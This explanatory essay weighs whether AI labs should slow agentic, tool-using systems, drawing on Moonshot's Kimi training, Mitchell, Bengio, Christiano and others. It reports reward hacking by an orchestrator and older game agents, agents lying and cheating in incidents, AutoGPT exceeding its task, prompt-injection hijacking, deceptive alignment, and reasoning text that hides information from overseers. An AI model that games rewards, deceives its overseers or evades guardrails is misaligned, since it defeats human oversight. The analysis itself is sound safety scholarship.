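# Should AI labs slow or avoid scaling agentic, tool-using systems? The safety case, the costs and a cautious deployment policy

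## What an agentic system is and what slowing one could mean

An agentic AI system, or agent, is an AI model that pursues a goal with little human direction by repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the result. The model is usually a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, and most of its actions are calls to other software, such as a search engine, a code runner or an email account. A task can take hours. AI labs now train models specifically for this work, and people disagree about whether they should. Critics say that a system that acts is more dangerous than one that only answers, and that labs should keep problem solving inside the model. Others reply that work done in visible steps is easier to oversee and too useful to give up, and that a lab that stopped alone would only lose business to its competitors.

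### From a single answer to a loop

A language model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The model described in *Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them. When someone types a question, a computer combines the text with those numbers to produce the next token (a word or part of one), adds it to the end and repeats. The model works only from its parameters and its context window, the material it can process at once. K3's context window holds a million tokens. In-parameter problem solving means answering from what training stored in the weights, without tools, outside memory or other agents.

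Many models write intermediate text before the answer, trying an approach, checking it and starting again. This written-out reasoning, or chain of thought, still needs no tools, but people can read it. Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that stays in the model's internal numbers and never becomes text. According to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, most of a language model's reasoning is latent, in huge arrays of numbers that people do not yet know how to interpret.

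To turn a model into an agent, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, or harness. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness by its purpose, which is to put in front of the model at every step everything useful for the task and nothing misleading. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes the cycle that coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex run. With the memory that most harnesses now add, it goes like this:

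1. A person gives a prompt. The scaffold places it in the context window with standing instructions, a list of tools and any notes from earlier sessions.
2. The model produces text. Where that text has the form of a tool call, for instance a command to run the tests in a folder, the scaffold picks it out and executes it. The model never touches the files directly.
3. The result, perhaps forty lines of test output, goes back into the context window.
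4. The window fills up, so the scaffold or the model saves the important points as a note and drops the rest.
5. The model produces the next step from the updated context.
6. A stopping rule ends the loop: the model declares the task complete, a check passes, or a limit on time or computing runs out.

Note-taking lets an agent work on a task for longer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher*, an account of a 2025 research agent, reports that an agent without memory management could overrun its context window within ten rounds. With a mechanism for keeping important information and discarding documents it no longer needed, the agent could continue a single task past fifty rounds.

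Tool results also expose an agent to prompt injection. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email. The agent reads that text in the same context window as the user's request and may follow the instructions as if the user had given them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes one result, called "hijacking", in which a malicious third party gets an agent to send out confidential information.

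Whether a system counts as an agent is a matter of degree. Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, sort systems by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the program just prints the model's output. At a higher level, the model picks a tool and fills in its settings. A multi-step agent differs from that by about one line of code, `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()`, which lets the model control whether the program continues. At the highest level, which they argue nobody should build, the model writes and runs new code. Ordinary coding agents now do this routinely, so whether the argument applies to them depends largely on a qualifier in the definition, "beyond predefined constraints". *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats "agenticness" as a scale with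 no cutoff. A system is more agentic when its goals are harder, its environment is more complex, it copes better with surprises and it works with less supervision.

### How orchestration moved into the weights

Orchestration means coordinating many steps, tools and copies of a model over a long task. In 2023 people mostly wrote it by hand. AISafety.info's definition of scaffolding, which reflects that period, is code around a model that extends what it can do, typically without changing the model's internals. Its example is Voyager, a system that played the video game Minecraft. Programmers gave GPT-4 an interface for controlling the game and a module that turned images into text. Without any change to GPT-4's parameters, the combination could make a diamond pickaxe from scratch, which was a hard task at the time for an AI that hadn't been trained to do it.

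Hand-written orchestration quickly becomes unwieldy. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* page traces the product to an employee who was trying to automate the daily collection of stock market information. After writing a hundred lines of if-this-then-that rules, she realised she was building a multi-agent system by hand and wondered why the model could not organise the work itself.

The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training changes its parameters to make behaviour that scores well more likely. For an agent, one attempt is a whole episode with dozens or hundreds of tool calls, so training reinforces the pattern of searches, commands and corrections that led to a good score. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) presents this as a shift from static imitation of text to learning through interaction.

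Agent Swarm, which Moonshot released on 27 January 2026, extends the method to teamwork. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes training one copy of the model as an orchestrator that can create sub-agents, give each a piece of the task and collect their answers. The sub-agents are frozen snapshots from earlier in training, and only the orchestrator's parameters change. The engineers froze the sub-agents because it is hard to tell which agent caused a team's wrong answer, and a right answer does not prove that every agent did well. With the sub-agents frozen, training can improve only the orchestrator's coordination. The practice tasks require wide searches or many documents, too much for one agent within its step limit, but the prompts never tell the model to split the work, so it has to discover that splitting helps.

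The score for each attempt is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The term r_perf measures the quality of the final result. With that reward alone, the orchestrator tended to do everything with a single agent, so the engineers added r_parallel, a bonus for creating sub-agents. But the orchestrator could collect this bonus by creating many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by means its designers did not intend. The term r_finish is meant to prevent this by rewarding subtasks that sub-agents complete. The weights on these two added terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the result counts.

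The time budget has the same effect. The engineers count "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each stage. If an orchestrator takes one step and starts three sub-agents that need 4, 6 and 20 steps, the stage counts as 21 steps. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 10 reduces the total to 11, while adding ten idle sub-agents doesn't reduce it at all. Moonshot reports that the method cuts the time for wide searches by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent.

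In April 2026, the K2.6 model raised the limit to 300 simultaneous sub-agents and more than 4,000 tool calls per task. The swarm now runs on K3. KDnuggets' *I Tried Kimi Agent and Here's What I Found* points out that Moonshot has claimed better large-scale search for K3 without publishing new capacity figures. Moonshot's newest model, K3.1 Pro, followed in October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more computing power spent on training after the initial text-prediction phase, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields of work.

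K3's own training went further than the swarm by varying the scaffold around the model. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a newsletter's close reading of the technical report, Moonshot changed the tools, memory, rules for managing context and use of sub-agents from one group of tasks to another. The training setup could also reproduce rival products such as Claude Code and Codex. Training and evaluation together used more than 51 million sandboxes, which are sealed-off virtual computers. The engineers assumed the model would cheat and wrote the scoring accordingly. For example, a web-development task earned nothing if the model faked the finished product.

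The distinction between solving a problem "inside the parameters" and solving it by "orchestration" is no longer clear, because knowing when to search, what to write down and how to divide a job among helpers is now partly stored in a model's weights. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* reports that scaffolds tend to get simpler as models absorb their functions, and that labs train frontier models with particular scaffolds in place. Removing the scaffold from such a model does not remove the skill, and another scaffold can put it back to use. The weights do not give the model access to outside systems, however, so it still needs tools to open a file or send an email.

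### One bug, fixed three ways

Suppose that an online shop's program now and then charges a customer twice.

A developer pastes a shop's payment function into a chat window and asks for help. The model, which was trained on a lot of similar code, replies that the function never checks whether an order has already gone through, and supplies a corrected version. People can later read only the conversation and any written reasoning the provider keeps, so they cannot inspect the internal computation behind the diagnosis. Nothing in the shop changes until the developer copies the code across, and the code may not work because the model has not run it. The exchange does not change the model's parameters.

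With a scaffold, a copy of the shop's code and permission to run commands, the same model can work on the bug itself. It searches the code, reads the error logs, writes a test that reproduces the double charge, edits two files and reruns the tests until they pass. If the scaffold logs every command and result, a reviewer can later see whether the agent deleted a failing test. The harm it could do depends on its permissions. In a sandbox containing only a copy of the code, the worst outcome is a bad patch, but if it also has the key to the live payment system, it can move real money. The edited files and any software packages it installed remain after the session, and its saved notes, including any mistakes in them, go into the context window next time.

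A group of agents would divide the job. The orchestrator might send one sub-agent to the payment code and another through six months of logs, while others write tests and review the patch. The group would record far more than a single agent, but the records would be spread across its members. In Moonshot's design, each sub-agent keeps its own notes and reports only key conclusions, so somebody who reads just the orchestrator's log learns that a timeout caused the fault, but not how the sub-agent reached that conclusion. The group can affect anything that any member can reach, and members pass text to one another. An instruction that an attacker planted in a customer's order note could therefore pass, through the log-reading agent's summary, to the agent with permission to change the code. The group would also leave more behind, including several sets of notes, abandoned versions of the program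 and perhaps a test server that nobody remembered to shut down.

### Four things a lab could slow

Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have trained it better, the company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to give it purchasing power. A large AI lab often fills all three roles, because it trains the model, builds products on it and uses them internally. For such a lab, "slowing down on agents" could mean slowing agentic training, the granting of tools and permissions to models, internal deployment or public release. The lab can slow any one of these without slowing the others.

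Labs train agentic skill through reinforcement learning on long tool-use episodes. A lab could slow this training by running fewer or shorter episodes, or by leaving out whole fields of work. Because this choice shapes the model's weights, it affects the model wherever it later runs. Agents also act on real machines during training. While Moonshot was developing K3, aggressive agents crashed or froze the lightweight containers it first used to isolate them, and the company moved to full virtual machines, which do not share the host computer's core software.

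Tools and permissions are quicker to change. A lab can require a person's approval for certain commands, make some folders read-only, cut off internet access or set different rules for different customers. It can also reverse any of these changes in an afternoon, since the skill is still in the model's weights.

Internal deployment means a lab using a model in its own work, often before any outsider has access. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation (speeding up the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips) late in K3's development. Delaying the public launch would not have affected that work, but would have left the lab as the model's only user for longer.

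A lab can release a model to the public as an online service or by publishing its weights. K3.1 Pro opened as an online service on 23 October 2026, with the full weights to follow by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights. That order makes sense because the lab can withdraw a tool, watch for misuse or shut the model down only while it runs solely as a service. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can write a scaffold and choose the permissions, and the lab's only remaining influence is what it trained into the model or kept out.

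## Arguments that problem solving is safer inside the model's parameters

The plainest version of the case against agents is about what labs train models to do. In April 2026 a pseudonymous user of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, made it in an obscure post titled "Scaling tool orchestration data will emerge different intelligence and LLMs". The argument has four premises:

1. A model without tools can do no more than give an answer.
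2. Persistence, outside memory and tools remove that limit.
3. Records of successful orchestration become training data for later models.
4. Nobody knows how this scales.

The conclusion is that labs should build problem-solving ability into the model's parameters and hold back on agents. All four premises are at least partly true, but together they don't justify that conclusion. The researchers who make the most similar scholarly arguments don't draw it either. Some object only to the most autonomous agents, and others want a different kind of model altogether.

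### How much of a limit one answer is

An answer does nothing until somebody acts on it, so the developer in the shop example could spot a bad fix before using it. That is a safeguard, but it limits only what the model does directly. Someone who wants to build a weapon may need just one good answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a model confined to a sealed-off computer can affect the world through the people who operate it.

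The answer can also be a program. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay, describes a hypothetical text predictor with no goals, no memory and no ability to think ahead for longer than about ten human seconds. Its user needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow and asks for the best way to get them. The model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that is, in effect, an agent. The script prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code comes back.

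The user in the story reads the script and decides not to run it. The essay then considers what might have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed or placed a dozen pointless orders. In the worst version, one copy of the model writes code to coordinate the others, and the programs grow into a system that improves itself. None of this requires the model to want to become an agent. Its training favoured good answers, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer. If the user forbids the model to call itself, its next reply recommends calling a different model.

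The worst version of this scenario is fiction, and many things would have to go right for the script to get that far. The first half is now realistic, since coding agents routinely write and run programs of this kind. The essay also concedes that declining to run the script would be much harder if an intelligent agent were working to get it run. Having a person decide whether to act on the model's answer therefore reduces the risk, as long as that person can understand what the model has produced. Anyone with some programming experience can check a ten-line script, but checking ten thousand lines is much harder.

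### What tools and memory add

Mitchell and colleagues give the fullest defence of the claim that risk grows as people hand over control. Each step up their scale of agents transfers another decision from people to the model. The model first decides when something happens, then how it happens, and finally what the program can do.

They then examine how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. For efficiency and helpfulness they find a mixture of benefits and risks. For privacy, security and safety they conclude that autonomy makes the risks worse. One reason is that actions which are harmless separately can do damage in combination. Another is that the wide access that makes an agent useful also makes it dangerous, since an agent that can make payments from a bank account can also empty it. Below the highest level of autonomy, developers control which code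 the agent can access, so they can prevent a leak, for instance by blocking contact with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can leak information in a way nobody foresaw.

Mitchell and colleagues reasoned their way to this ranking from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and did not count harms at each level. Their main historical example is from 1980, when American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found the error. The incident is good evidence for keeping a person who can overrule the system, but it doesn't show whether an agent that books flights needs one.

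The ranking also does not favour large closed models. Mitchell and colleagues oppose only the top level and prefer "semi-autonomous" systems, which can use tools while people keep some control. They also trace several risks, including false information and inconsistent behaviour, to the underlying model, so those risks are present even when the model only produces text.

Tools replace one limit with several others, such as the agent's permissions, its budget and the number of steps it may take, so the Hacker News premise that tools "remove" the limit is too strong. Tools also differ in how much they widen what a model can do, from very little for a calculator to a great deal for a bank login. If the danger comes from access, a lab can restrict access without giving up tools.

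Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, propose rules of roughly this kind for agents that use websites on someone's behalf. They argue that people entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. In return, the agent must stay within the scope its user authorised, carry credentials that show this authority, and meet duties of loyalty and care to its user, much as a human agent must in law. An agent that shops for its user and quietly collects training data for its maker has exceeded its scope. Extending the login standards that websites already use could provide an auditable record of who authorised what.

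This answers part of Mitchell's worry. The website checks the credentials, so an agent that can write any code still can't spend from an account it has no authority to use. But credentials show who authorised an agent, not whose instructions it is following. If an attacker hijacks an agent through a planted message, its credentials are still valid. The scheme also works best with agents that identify themselves. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating Wikipedia articles. Volunteers noticed, it identified itself as an AI, and they banned it. Pattison and colleagues also describe an arms race in which other agents evade websites' detection checks. They concede that misaligned goals, collusion between agents and cascading failures remain serious dangers, and they say that, with so much investment already under way, their question is not quite whether to build agents.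 Mitchell and colleagues' objection to full autonomy is about that question, so bounded authority leaves it largely unanswered.

### What training on agentic work does to a model

The premise about training data is sound because labs do train models on orchestration, as Moonshot did with K2.5. It is harder to tell whether that training is what makes a model dangerous.

In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* offered some hypotheses about the causes of a series of serious incidents, including one involving OpenAI models in July. One is that models first learn to imitate text that people wrote in pursuit of goals, and so pick up patterns that reflect those goals. Another is that after reinforcement learning, the system goes on behaving as if the rewards were still coming. Bengio calls the result goal-seeking, by which he means only that the system selects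 actions likely to achieve certain ends, whether or not anyone wrote those ends down.

Labs apply reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers, tasks with tools, and replies that human raters judge. Only the tasks with tools are agentic training. A model can learn to flatter people from the raters' scores alone, and then do so in an ordinary chat window. So on Bengio's account, a lab that stopped agentic training but continued the rest would still produce a goal-seeking system, even if it moved the work into the model's parameters. That system would have fewer ways to act and less practice at long tasks, both of which matter.

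Bengio expects the misbehaviour to become more severe as models improve, because a larger model that has trained for longer is better at finding actions that achieve its goals. The 2025 paper appeals to the precautionary principle: when a harm could be extreme and nobody can estimate its likelihood, developers should evaluate the risk before they take it. This is probably the best use of the premise that nobody knows how orchestration scales. But the same ignorance applies to closed models, because nobody can predict everything that a model with ten times as many parameters will be able to do. Uncertainty is a reason to go slowly and test often with either approach, but not a particular reason to prefer the one without tools.

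### Scientist AI

Bengio's alternative is a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this as a bet on architecture, in which growing capability would go into theories and predictions instead of open-ended agency.

The 2025 paper divides agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three before people risk losing control of it, and that removing any one would prevent most such risks. Taking away a model's tools reduces its affordances but not its goal-directedness or intelligence. Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals, and its only action is to report a probability, but its intelligence can keep growing.

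It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the available data, in the form of statements about causes and effects. An inference machine then uses those theories to answer questions. The weight that a theory T receives, given the data D, is

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) · 2^(−L(T))

Here P(D | T) is the probability of seeing that data if the theory is true, and L(T) is the length of the theory in bits. A theory gains weight by fitting the data and loses half its weight for every extra bit needed to state it. To estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X, the inference machine averages over all the theories:

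P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D)

Suppose that two equally short theories fit everything known about a new chemical. Under one, the chemical is harmless; under the other, a spill would injure someone 80% of the time. Ordinary training may settle on either theory, and a system that settled on the first would confidently predict that the chemical is safe. Averaging the two theories gives a 40% chance of injury from a spill. The main reason for the design is to produce this kind of caution. In practice, nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average. As of 2025, researchers had tried the relevant methods only on narrow problems with short theories.

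Scientist AI's most immediate use would be as a guardrail for ordinary agents. When an agent proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold people have set. *AI Safety* (2026) treats this as one layer among several, alongside independent verification and operational controls. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way round it. A guardrail for the best agents would therefore have to be one of the most capable models in the world.

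The main progress in 2026 was theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous system. One is that the training data must distinguish what people say from what is true. If a company says that its product is safe, the data records only that the company said so, and the system has to estimate whether the product is safe. That should stop the system from simply repeating what people say or adopting the goals behind it.

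Another condition is that training must never reward the system for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Developers may add later events to the data for a future training run, but only as facts for the system to explain. The condition rules out the loop described in the Hacker News post, in which successful actions shape the next model. It also rules out much tool-free training, because rewarding a chatbot for replies that please people selects for an effect on the world.

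The central result is a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by the size of their errors. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

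Bengio and colleagues think that R is tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot gradually harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical turns in each user's conversations, or 10,000 turns altogether. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all of them would be 10^−20,000. They give the number only for a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. It shouldn't, because a single blind spot could cause the same mistake in every conversation. (The example also shows how a system that does nothing but talk could cause serious harm over time.)

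The bound follows from a few lines of algebra if C is limited. The more important question is whether C and R are small, and nobody can compute either of them directly in practice. The paper leaves experiments to future work and sets aside deliberate misuse, prompt injection and the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail. The source for these plans is Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a largely promotional article from November 2026. Labs cannot yet adopt Scientist AI in place of their agents because it is still a research programme.

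Even if Bengio and colleagues' proposal works, it would not show that problem solving is safer inside the model's parameters, because they propose something close to the opposite. Their 2026 paper identifies the root problem as "learned implicit agency", meaning goals that arise in the weights without anybody specifying them. When a task needs an agent, they want the agency to be in scaffolding code that people can read and audit, with the predictor checking each step.

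### Anyone can add the loop

Other people can turn a model without goals or tools into an agent by supplying them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that this is true of their own design, Scientist AI. A user could ask it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, have outside software carry out the answer, feed back the result and ask again. The researchers propose using a second copy of the system to screen questions and answers for danger, and they say that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international agreements.

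An ordinary closed model is easier to convert into an agent because it has already learned to follow instructions. Voyager turned an unmodified GPT-4 into a Minecraft-playing agent in 2023. The result can be a capability overhang, meaning ability a model already has that suddenly becomes usable once someone builds the right tools or scaffold. A lab that trained ever larger models and never tried them with tools would not know how large the overhang was, and its customers might find out first.

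There are two decent replies. A lab that has not released the weights can look for customers who are running the model in a loop and cut them off. And a model that was never trained on long tasks with tools should be worse at them, or labs would have little reason to spend so much on that training. Holding back on agentic training would then make agents weaker, perhaps for long enough to be useful, but would not prevent people from building them. The value of that delay depends on how much of the ability outsiders can recover with a good scaffold, which has to be tested.

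### Larger models, less to inspect

Keeping problem solving inside the parameters also makes oversight harder. A model that can't search must have stored the facts it needs, and one that can't run code must do its calculations internally. Matching an agent's performance without these tools would probably take more parameters, more training or longer internal computation. A reviewer can check the query and web page an agent used to look up a drug dose, but has no comparable record when a model recalls the dose from its weights.

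The system in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues faces a version of this problem, which is known as eliciting latent knowledge and concerns how to get a model to report what its internal state really represents. The system has to express its explanations as plain statements, and the probabilities it gives those statements feed into the final answer, so training should penalize an explanation that doesn't support the answer. But this works only for knowledge that can be put into words, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that other internal representations could stay hidden. A conventional model that answers everything from memory is unlikely to have a smaller gap than a system designed for honesty.

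Those who think problem solving is safer inside a model's parameters can argue that adding tools doesn't make the model smaller. Kimi K3 is both very large and an agent, and people can't read its orchestration skill in its weights either. In practice, the choice is often between an opaque model and an equally opaque one with a log of its actions. The log is extra evidence, and some researchers think it makes agents easier to oversee than models without tools, but the tools that produce the log also let the model do more.

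## Arguments that visible, external reasoning is safer

Researchers who consider agents the safer choice usually compare a large model that answers directly with a smaller model that can do the same work when a scaffold takes it through many readable steps. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that the smaller model with the scaffold is safer. He had helped set up a team that tested models for dangerous abilities, and he wanted it to publish more about how well agents worked. Because publishing might help people build better agents, he had to consider how bad that would be.

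### Small models, readable steps

Christiano had in mind programs like AutoGPT, which in 2023 gave a language model a goal and repeatedly prompted it for the next step. The model tends to choose steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly. Its predictions of what people would approve of therefore influence the whole task, and Christiano thought that even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people found unacceptable. This approach also doesn't require anyone to turn the goal into a score that the model could hack.

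Christiano worries about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while holding goals that its developers do not want. He expects this to become more likely as models trained end to end grow more complex. If a scaffold supplies part of a system's ability, a lab can reach a given level of capability, such as being able to help with safety research, with a smaller model, which should lower this risk.

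Dividing a task into parts that people understand also gives them more chances to intervene. A developer watching an agent fix the online shop's double charge could reject its diagnosis, correct its test or block its access to the payment files before any code changed. With the chat model, she could only accept or reject the answer.

Christiano hoped that such agents would also help people build stronger systems they could trust. Researchers would let a weak model reason in writing and divide up problems until it performed above its usual level, then train it to produce the better results directly. This puts the ability back into the weights, so the training method matters a lot. Christiano prefers to reward steps that an overseer judges sensible, whether or not they later succeed. The model then gains nothing from a trick that the overseer would reject. One reader objected that the model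 could still learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes, especially if the overseer is another model.

Christiano tentatively guessed that better agents would do more good than harm. But he said he would strongly discourage anyone from working on them as a way to make AI safer, because other researchers would find the improvements anyway.

### Goals in plain language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers, argued in 2023 that agents built from language models are unusually predictable. Their "language agent" combines a model with files that list the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which GPT-3.5 controlled the residents. The software recorded what each resident saw, then prompted the model to pick out the important memories and write a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, had the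 goal of running in a local election and spent a day asking neighbours for their votes. Anyone could read his file to find out what he was trying to do.

Older agents learned to maximize a score, and often learned behavior their developers didn't intend. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the trainers awarded points for hitting targets, and the agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys after it had more than it could use. With a language agent, the developer can write that it should try to win the race, and the model can interpret that instruction.

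Plain language can still be ambiguous. In 2023 the British tax lawyer Dan Neidle reported that AutoGPT, asked only to find advisers advertising tax avoidance schemes, also tried to alert the tax authority.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also put numbers on their argument. They started from an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith of the chance that people permanently lose control of artificial general intelligence, if somebody builds it:

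0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The factors are the probabilities that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems meet situations which lead them to seek power, that this grows until humanity is disempowered, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. Each assumes that the earlier ones have come true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judged that language agents reduce the first and third "very substantially" and the second moderately. If those words mean a tenfold cut and a halving, the calculation becomes

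0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005

or 0.05%. If they mean cuts of a half and a quarter, the answer is 1.9%. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 40 although the argument behind them is the same, so neither tells us much about how safe language agents are.

The argument also assumes that the model does not know it is running an agent. Nobody tells it, its weights do not change while the agent works, and it can carry a plan forward only in notes that people can read. That assumption was doubtful even in 2023, because the prompts contain clues. If a prompt lists three failed approaches, and the model would have tried those same three first, it can infer that it is probably in a loop with earlier copies of itself. The assumption is plainly false for models that labs train inside scaffolds.

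Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that building no agents at all may be safer still, but they worry that a model without tools might develop goals unexpectedly as it improves. They recommend that anyone who is going to invest in agents choose language agents.

### Agency from a scaffold and agency from training

Two agents can look alike from the outside but have different sources of goal-directed behaviour. *On the future of language models* distinguishes three sources. The model may be imitating a person from its training text, developers may have written a scaffold that states a goal and prompts the model for plans, or they may have fine-tuned the model (trained it further) in a way that selected for getting things done.

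The essay strongly favors agency that comes from the scaffold, because people can read such an agent's plans and edit its goals. When agency comes from fine-tuning, the goals form in the weights and developers may never understand them. Combining the two methods could be worse than it looks, because a system whose agency comes mainly from its weights may have a reason to misrepresent its plans in the text that people read.

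The essay's rule is that developers should fine-tune models to give honest, helpful answers to particular questions, not to succeed at large tasks in the outside world. It accepts trying several scaffolds on a wide variety of tasks, but warns that an automated search for the one that does best on a fixed set of tasks might select for hidden goals. Moonshot broke the fine-tuning rule with K2.5 when it rewarded an orchestrator for completing whole jobs through sub-agents.

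The obvious threat to this approach is that it may perform worse than end-to-end training, which optimises the whole agent for results. The AI researcher Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that, over 70 years, general methods with more computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems with human knowledge built into them. Hand-designed scaffolds could be overtaken in the same way. The essay argues that readable agents can use more computing power too, for instance by having models propose new scaffolds that people can still follow. Developers might also accept somewhat weaker agents in return for transparency. One reader who replied to the essay is more confident, giving a probability above 90% that a concerted effort could produce safe scaffolded agents able to do almost all human-level alignment research, with an underlying model that could not do serious strategic planning while computing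 a single token. This is a personal judgement, and it depends on labs making the effort.

### Predictions that agent training overtook

In a comment on Christiano's essay, Oliver Habryka doubted that labs would keep building agents from readable parts. He expected them to train models by reinforcement learning in complicated, game-like environments, because that was probably the fastest way to get working agents. He thought this was among the worst ways for AI to develop if people wanted to align it. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would improve agents' performance marginally at most. He also revised the essay to clarify that he was defending better scaffolds, not this kind of training.

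Habryka was right about what labs would do. Moonshot trained K3 this way, then spent much more computing power training K3.1 Pro the same way, which a company would be unlikely to do for a marginal gain. Christiano also wrote that agents might reach human-level usefulness before anyone saw serious reward hacking. By 2026, Moonshot was designing its scoring on the assumption that K3 would cheat, and Bengio was trying to explain why agents had lied and cheated in serious incidents. Christiano's forecast was about agents that nobody had trained end to end, so later events have made it outdated without really testing it.

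Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to attract investment because they were capable, easy to use and easy to explain. They warned that investment would go to reinforcement learning instead if language agents were bad at tasks that need practice. Labs then applied reinforcement learning to the language models themselves, which combined the two kinds of agent that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had contrasted.

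Nadav Brandes's *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (2023) argued that language models were less prone to develop agency than systems that learn through open-ended reinforcement learning. A later review called this claim "somewhat incorrect" because people had deliberately built structures around the models to make them into agents. The reviewer still thought that language models could be a safe foundation for non-agentic AI.

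Some of the 2023 predictions have held up better. Christiano expected models trained for results to keep taking steps that at least look comprehensible and to keep using tools made for people. Coding agents still run ordinary commands and write notes in English. He also gave a 50% chance that dividing a problem among helpers, each seeing only its own part, would improve performance about as much as written-out reasoning does. Moonshot's swarm works this way and speeds up wide searches, but a speedup on one type of task isn't enough to show whether the improvement is that large.

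### Whether the text shows the real work

A readable step can misrepresent what the model computed. Brandes returned to the subject in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* in December 2024, after OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model. He objected to open-ended reinforcement learning, by which he means rewarding a model for solving hard problems. He argued that a model rewarded for its final answer will produce any text that helps it get there. The text might look like ordinary logic while its choice of words carries extra information that only the model can use.

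One participant doubted that a model's reasoning happens in the text it writes, whether or not the model was trained with reinforcement learning. In this participant's view, the text shows only part of the model's internal computation, which has far more dimensions than words can express. Others pointed to research on latent reasoning, which saves steps but would leave less text to read.

A machine-learning researcher who debated Brandes answered with a thought experiment. Two models must learn to solve problems such as finding the remainder when 6 + 2 is divided by 5, which is 3. The larger model learns to give the answer immediately. The smaller one cannot, so its trainers ask it to work step by step and reward the whole solution whenever the answer is right. It then does as well as the larger model. Because the smaller model could not solve the problems before it learned to write out the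 steps, its answers probably depend on them. The trainers can check by changing one step to a plausible mistake and seeing whether the answer changes too.

This argument is good when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing. It gets weaker as models improve, because they can do more of the work internally and add an explanation afterwards. For this reason, Christiano expected written-out reasoning to become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty. The researcher who debated Brandes suggested two precautions. Software could paraphrase the reasoning at intervals, which should destroy any code hidden in the wording, or one model could reason freely while another checked the result for safety and wrote the reply. Experiments are needed to find out how far written-out reasoning can be trusted.

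If the scaffold logs each tool command as it runs, the log is accurate even when the model's explanation is false. But a long task can involve thousands of commands, and a reviewer may understand each one without seeing their overall purpose.

### Scaffolds are easy to copy and change

Training a frontier model takes a large company, but anyone who can program a little and write clear English can improve a scaffold. Much of the early work on scaffolds was open source, so useful changes soon spread to other projects. Programmers copy what works, and for many of them that means an agent that can make money with little supervision. Even if every developer reads the code, the versions that spread may be the ones that act most independently.

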